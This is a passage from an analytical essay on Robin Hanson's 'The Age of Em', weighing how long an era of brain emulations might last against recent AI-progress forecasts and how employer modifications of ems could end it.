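Hanson doubted that closed projects of this kind get very far. He opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to suddenly take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the project got no further because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

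Yudkowsky put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't, because Engelbart's results did too little to improve his team's own abilities. He also complained that Hanson models new minds only as cheaper labour that speeds up growth, without looking at what goes on inside them.

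The em project differs from Engelbart's in the way Yudkowsky says. A better mouse made Engelbart's engineers slightly more productive, while a project that halves the cost of an em can double its staff the same day. Hanson's point about communities still counts against the em project, since a million copies of a few dozen engineers will tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things. But that is mainly a reason to expect many projects to share the gains, and an AI that replaces ems would end their era whether one project or a whole industry built it.

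### How many years were left

Hanson's estimate of centuries has not held up well. The evaluation group METR rates AI models by how long humans need for the tasks the models can complete. Its original chart showed this task length doubling every four months. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, R is already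 at or below about three years, the value in the bottom row of the first table.

Other evidence suggests a larger R. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 and 41 times too long. But a 40-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's pace if AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark. Naam thinks the gap is widening. Even if these doubts put R at 15, Hanson's formula would give an em era of one or two doublings.

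Hanson has defended his view that ems will arrive before other human-level AI. When the writer Calum Chace called this view dogmatic, Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that the opposite view was no less dogmatic. In the book he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in a later blog post he raised this to 80%. He argued in the post that AI would improve gradually, through many separate tools, and that ems would take back many of the jobs humans had lost to software because they would run on the same fast hardware. He thought it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights that quickly produced a system able to do nearly everything. The AI of 2026 doesn't fit his picture of separate tools well, since the same general-purpose models write software, do mathematics and help with AI research.

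Hanson has since sounded less committed to ems coming first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting AI to dominate the economy sometime in the next few centuries, perhaps as ems and perhaps in some more alien form. But he hasn't dropped the age of em scenario, and gave a talk on it at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026.

A small R weakens Hanson's scenario because it shortens any em era and also makes it unlikely that ems come first. Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, so AI progress would have to stall for about twenty years for ems to come first. If it stalled because the remaining problems were hard, R would be large, and Hanson's ten doublings would look reasonable. If it stalled because governments had banned the last few steps, R would still be about three years of work, and the em era would last only as long as the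 ban.

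## When a society of modified ems stops being an em era

Hanson told Scientific American that the age of em lasts until "the economy changes yet again to something new", which leaves open how new it has to be. The past eras he studies ended when growth sped up sharply, so he could wait until the economy started to double in hours. But the economy might go on doubling every month while its workers turned into creatures nobody would recognize. His chapters on marriage and religion would then be wrong long before the growth rate changed. Three other tests for the end of the era are worth trying:

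1. Earnings: ordinary ems can no longer earn enough to rent the hardware they run on.
2. Psychology: the workers no longer have the feelings, wants and habits of people.
3. Prediction: social science based on humans no longer predicts what the workers do.

The prediction test matters most to the book because Hanson usually reasons from human behavior. As the economist Bryan Caplan describes the argument on Econlib (2016), humans typically do X in situation Y, and ems are copies of humans, so ems will typically do X too. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argues that employers would copy the most robot-like humans, so ems would differ little from other AI even if nobody tweaked them. Judging by who is productive today, Hanson thinks ems would instead tend to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable. The choice might depend on the job, with firms preferring Caplan's candidates for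 drafting contracts and Hanson's for management.

### An em that needs 10% less computing power

A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's Overcoming Bias reply to Alexander's review, described a very small change that could take over a whole industry. Researchers modify an em to do the same work with 10% less processing power, and in return the modified ems pay the researchers 5% of their wages.

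Suppose an ordinary em costs $100 a day to run and competition has pushed its wage down to $100. A modified em earns the same wage but pays only $90 for hardware and 5% of its wage to the researchers, which leaves a $5 profit. That profit leads people to run more modified ems, which pushes the wage down until the profit is gone, at about $94.74. An ordinary em still costs $100 a day, so its wage no longer covers the cost of running it.

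The switch could be very quick. It would need no new hardware, because the hardware that ran nine ordinary ems can run ten modified ones. Copies called "spurs" do most em work. An em makes them at the start of a workday, and they end or retire when the day is over. If the tweak doesn't change memories or skills, an employer could make the next day's spurs from the modified version.

By the earnings test, the em era would then be over within days, although hardly anything about the society would have changed. The modified engineer would remember the same childhood and work with the same friends. If output grows in proportion to the number of workers, it rises by 11%, but an economy that doubles monthly grows that much in less than five days anyway. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives Windows 10 replacing Windows 8 as an example of a new technology that quickly dominates an old one, but that replacement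 didn't end the age of personal computers.

So the earnings test should be whether any recognizable copies of people can still make a living, regardless of what happens to the first unmodified scans. The cheaper em easily passes this test. Even seven such savings in a row, which would more than halve the cost of an em, need not end the era. But they might do some damage, because an engineer who checks only that an em still does its job could accidentally remove a trait that doesn't show at work, and each later version would lack it too.

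The reader also thought licence fees would attract many researchers and speed up the search for tweaks, which seems right. He added that researchers without competitors could collect their 5% indefinitely, but the fees would attract competitors.

### Workers who want only to work

In his *Book review*, Alexander worries about where such competition leads. He imagines a company making electric car batteries that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like it. The economy still grows, but nobody is left to enjoy it. Alexander takes this idea of an "Ascended Economy" from the philosopher Nick Land, and he sees the age of em as an early stage of it.

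He thinks three tweaks would take ems most of the way:

- Suppressed sexuality. Hanson himself suggests that ems might accept this, perhaps with a switch to turn desire back on. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he can already do it with a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil.
- Permanent stimulants. Employers could keep all their workers on a simulated version of Adderall, a drug that aids concentration.
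- Control of the reward centres, the parts of the brain that make an experience feel good. If bosses held the switch, Alexander thinks, the workers would be worse off than slaves.

With all three in full use, workers would never think, or want to think, about anything except their task. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between that world and the Ascended Economy.

Hanson replies that Alexander has too little respect for how human minds work. Our habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects competition to repair and repurpose them more often than it discards them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their work often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help with. Hanson's best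 example is Alexander himself, who has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs that made him forget sex and concentrate harder would make him more productive overall.

This is a good answer to permanent stimulants, at least for scientists and managers, but it is weaker for routine work. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that cash machines don't keep up social relationships the way bank clerks did.

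Hanson's own scenario also weakens the argument about breaks. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson says that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at 1% a minute. After an hour's work, an em's performance has fallen by 6% and it needs a six-minute break. Its average performance is 97% during the hour, but only 88% if we count the break. An employer who ends the tired copy each hour and loads a rested one stays at 97%, and so gets about 10% more work from the same hardware. One em still has to rest, but it can be copied into thousands of workers who never take a break. This requires no tweaks, and the workers would still be psychologically human and would remember having had plenty of time off.

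The on-off switch would let employers keep workers' sexual desire and turn it off when they wanted. Even a workforce without sexual desire wouldn't end the em era by any of the tests, since social scientists can study celibate people in monasteries.

Control of reward is a much bigger change, and Hanson's reply to Alexander doesn't address it. When he quotes Alexander's argument, he leaves out the passage about reward centres. One could try to extend Hanson's argument to cover it. An engineer who wants a jolt of pleasure from her boss may hide a crack that she would report if she wanted her bridge to stand. Employers would have to measure everything they cared about, as they do now when they pay bonuses, and in many jobs they can't.

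That would delay reward control but not rule it out. A careful employer could leave a worker's curiosity, friendships and tea breaks in place and adjust how pleasant each one felt to suit the firm. The worker would keep every habit that Hanson defends but would want only what the employer had chosen.

Hanson's case against em slavery helps a little more. As Alexander reports it, Hanson expects strong rule of law, thinks slaves are less productive than free workers, and sees little profit in enslaving someone who already works for subsistence wages. But bosses would want control of reward to get more effort, and low wages don't remove that motive. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. One who gladly worked 14 would do 17% more on the same hardware, a bigger gain than the saving that spread through the industry in the last example. Most people would refuse, but Alexander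 says an em economy can copy the 1% who don't object to something and ignore the rest.

These workers could still count as copies of people for the earnings test, but they would fail the psychology test. They would also make many of Hanson's predictions unreliable. Economists explain wages, career changes and saving for retirement by assuming that workers want things for themselves. If employers decide what workers want, those theories apply only to the employers.

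Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and says he isn't offering "any long term assurances". That limit is fair for a book about that era, but it makes his defence depend on how long employers would take to find and adopt such tweaks, which he doesn't estimate.

### Smarter ems

Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* quotes from a Reddit question-and-answer session in which someone asked Hanson whether the upper limits of human intellect would still hold science back in an em world. Hanson answered that ems would eventually become more intelligent, but he doubted that this would matter much. A reader of his book who talked with him about evolutionary search got the impression that he wasn't very confident that such a search would fail to make ems much more intelligent, but that he thought even a success would not change em society dramatically.

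He gave no reason on Reddit, but the book's structure offers some support. He explains in the *Introduction* that it starts with physics and engineering, moves to economics, and ends with sociology and psychology. A dense city has to get rid of its heat however clever its residents are. Wages stay close to the cost of hardware as long as anyone can copy a good worker. The later chapters, on subjects such as friendship and religion, depend on residents resembling the people social scientists have studied. As ems got smarter, these later chapters would tend to become inaccurate first.

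That doesn't mean the em era would continue, because the predictions that stay accurate longest would be true of almost any software workers. An economy run by AI with nothing human about it would also have cooling pipes and cheap labour.

Ordinary ems would also find it hard to earn a living beside smarter ones. Hanson told MIT IDE that humans can keep many jobs alongside machines that are very different from them, but ems are such close substitutes for humans that if they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them. A smarter em is an even closer substitute for an ordinary em. Hanson separately argues that ems might keep working alongside other kinds of AI because mental work is very varied and old technologies often survive in varied conditions, which is why people still walk and build with wood. He thinks his scenario would stay fairly relevant even if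 ems earned only 10% of world income. This argument may well be right about AI that is good at different things from ems, but it doesn't help an ordinary em whose rival is good at all the same things and a bit better at each.

Ordinary ems might keep some work if smarter ems need larger, more expensive brains. A smarter em that needs 50% more hardware has to do 50% more work to justify the expense. It might do that when designing a power station but not when answering routine letters, so ordinary ems would still answer the letters. If the extra intelligence needs no extra hardware, ordinary ems would lose that work too.

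Whether the era has ended then depends on how much smarter the winners are. A society of people somewhat cleverer than any living physicist, who still fell in love and worried about their careers, would pass all three tests. Hanson treats larger changes in brain size, and even the merging of minds, as variations on his main scenario. But he predicts ems' behaviour from evidence about humans, which doesn't cover minds far beyond the human range.

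*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ems would never form a recognizable stage. Its author expects ems to be easy to alter. Engineers could make any neuron fire on command and change the number of receptors on a cell's surface, which would let them change what a mind finds pleasant or painful. They could also run billions of cheap experiments to learn what each brain structure does. "The Boss", the author's name for anyone who uses ems for profit, would want more output, better concentration, fast links to other computers, and preferably workers to whom nobody owes moral duties. An altered em provides these better than a faithful copy does. Since the author calls a considerably altered em "neuromorphic", there is no em economy if ems are malleable enough.

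This conclusion depends partly on definitions. The author admits that an em with many software tools attached could be called either neuromorphic or just highly enhanced. We could call the whole workforce neuromorphic and still have Hanson's clans, cities and careers. The argument about motives is stronger, because employers have a reason to keep modifying ems after the first useful tweak and to remove whatever makes a worker a person with rights. A society that let them do so would fail the psychology test whatever we called its workers. The post also assumes that brains are easy to improve, which Hanson denies.

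### Whether a short era is worth studying

Hanson reports that some critics of his drafts wanted to hear about the very distant future instead of the next era. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor finds the book too conservative to deal with later eras, when more unusual minds might dominate. This complaint is serious if the em era lasts only weeks, because the scenario would then leave out whatever comes next, which would last longer and matter more.

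Anders Sandberg, who has also written extensively about brain emulation, accepts in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that the age may soon evolve into "something far more radical". He still expects the book to become a classic, partly because it gives readers so much to disagree with and write about. He treats its detailed, consistent scenario as a baseline, so that others can change an assumption and see what happens. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes that would radically alter the outcome, such as whatever it would take to make lives precious again. Employers' control of reward is a good candidate, since it changes what everyone wants without changing the hardware, the cities or the price of labour.

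Sandberg also thinks the economic argument holds whether the workers are ems or AI, because in both cases the economy can turn capital almost directly into labour. That gives the book some value even if ems never arrive, though it does much less to support the chapters on social life.

Hanson defended writing about the em era by telling Scientific American that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. On Overcoming Bias, he adds that understanding the em era should help anyone who wants to study what comes after it.

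Hanson tried this himself in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias. Around the middle of each past era, he writes, people made advances in both calculating and communicating. Foragers acquired reasoning and language, farmers acquired mathematics and writing, and industrial societies acquired computers and electronic communication. These advances didn't speed up growth at the time, but the following era is hard to imagine without them. He guesses that ems might invent a language for expressing and manipulating brain states, or better markets for pooling their beliefs. He calls these "crude speculations" from three data points.

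A language for brain states could let ems share thoughts directly and do some of their thinking on extra hardware, which is close to what The Boss wanted. Hanson guesses that this change, which could make ems psychologically unlike us, would come in the middle of the era. By his measure the era would continue, because the growth rate would stay the same, but by the psychology test it might already have ended.

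Hanson's claim that the em era would help us understand its successor is most convincing if ems create that successor by modifying themselves. Laws on who may copy or alter a mind, and employers' choices about what kind of people to copy, would then shape what came next. Even a six-week era would give kilo-ems about 115 subjective years to settle these matters. If the successor is instead an AI that people had nearly finished before the first em ran, its character would depend much more on the laboratory that trained it than on anything described in *The Age of Em*.
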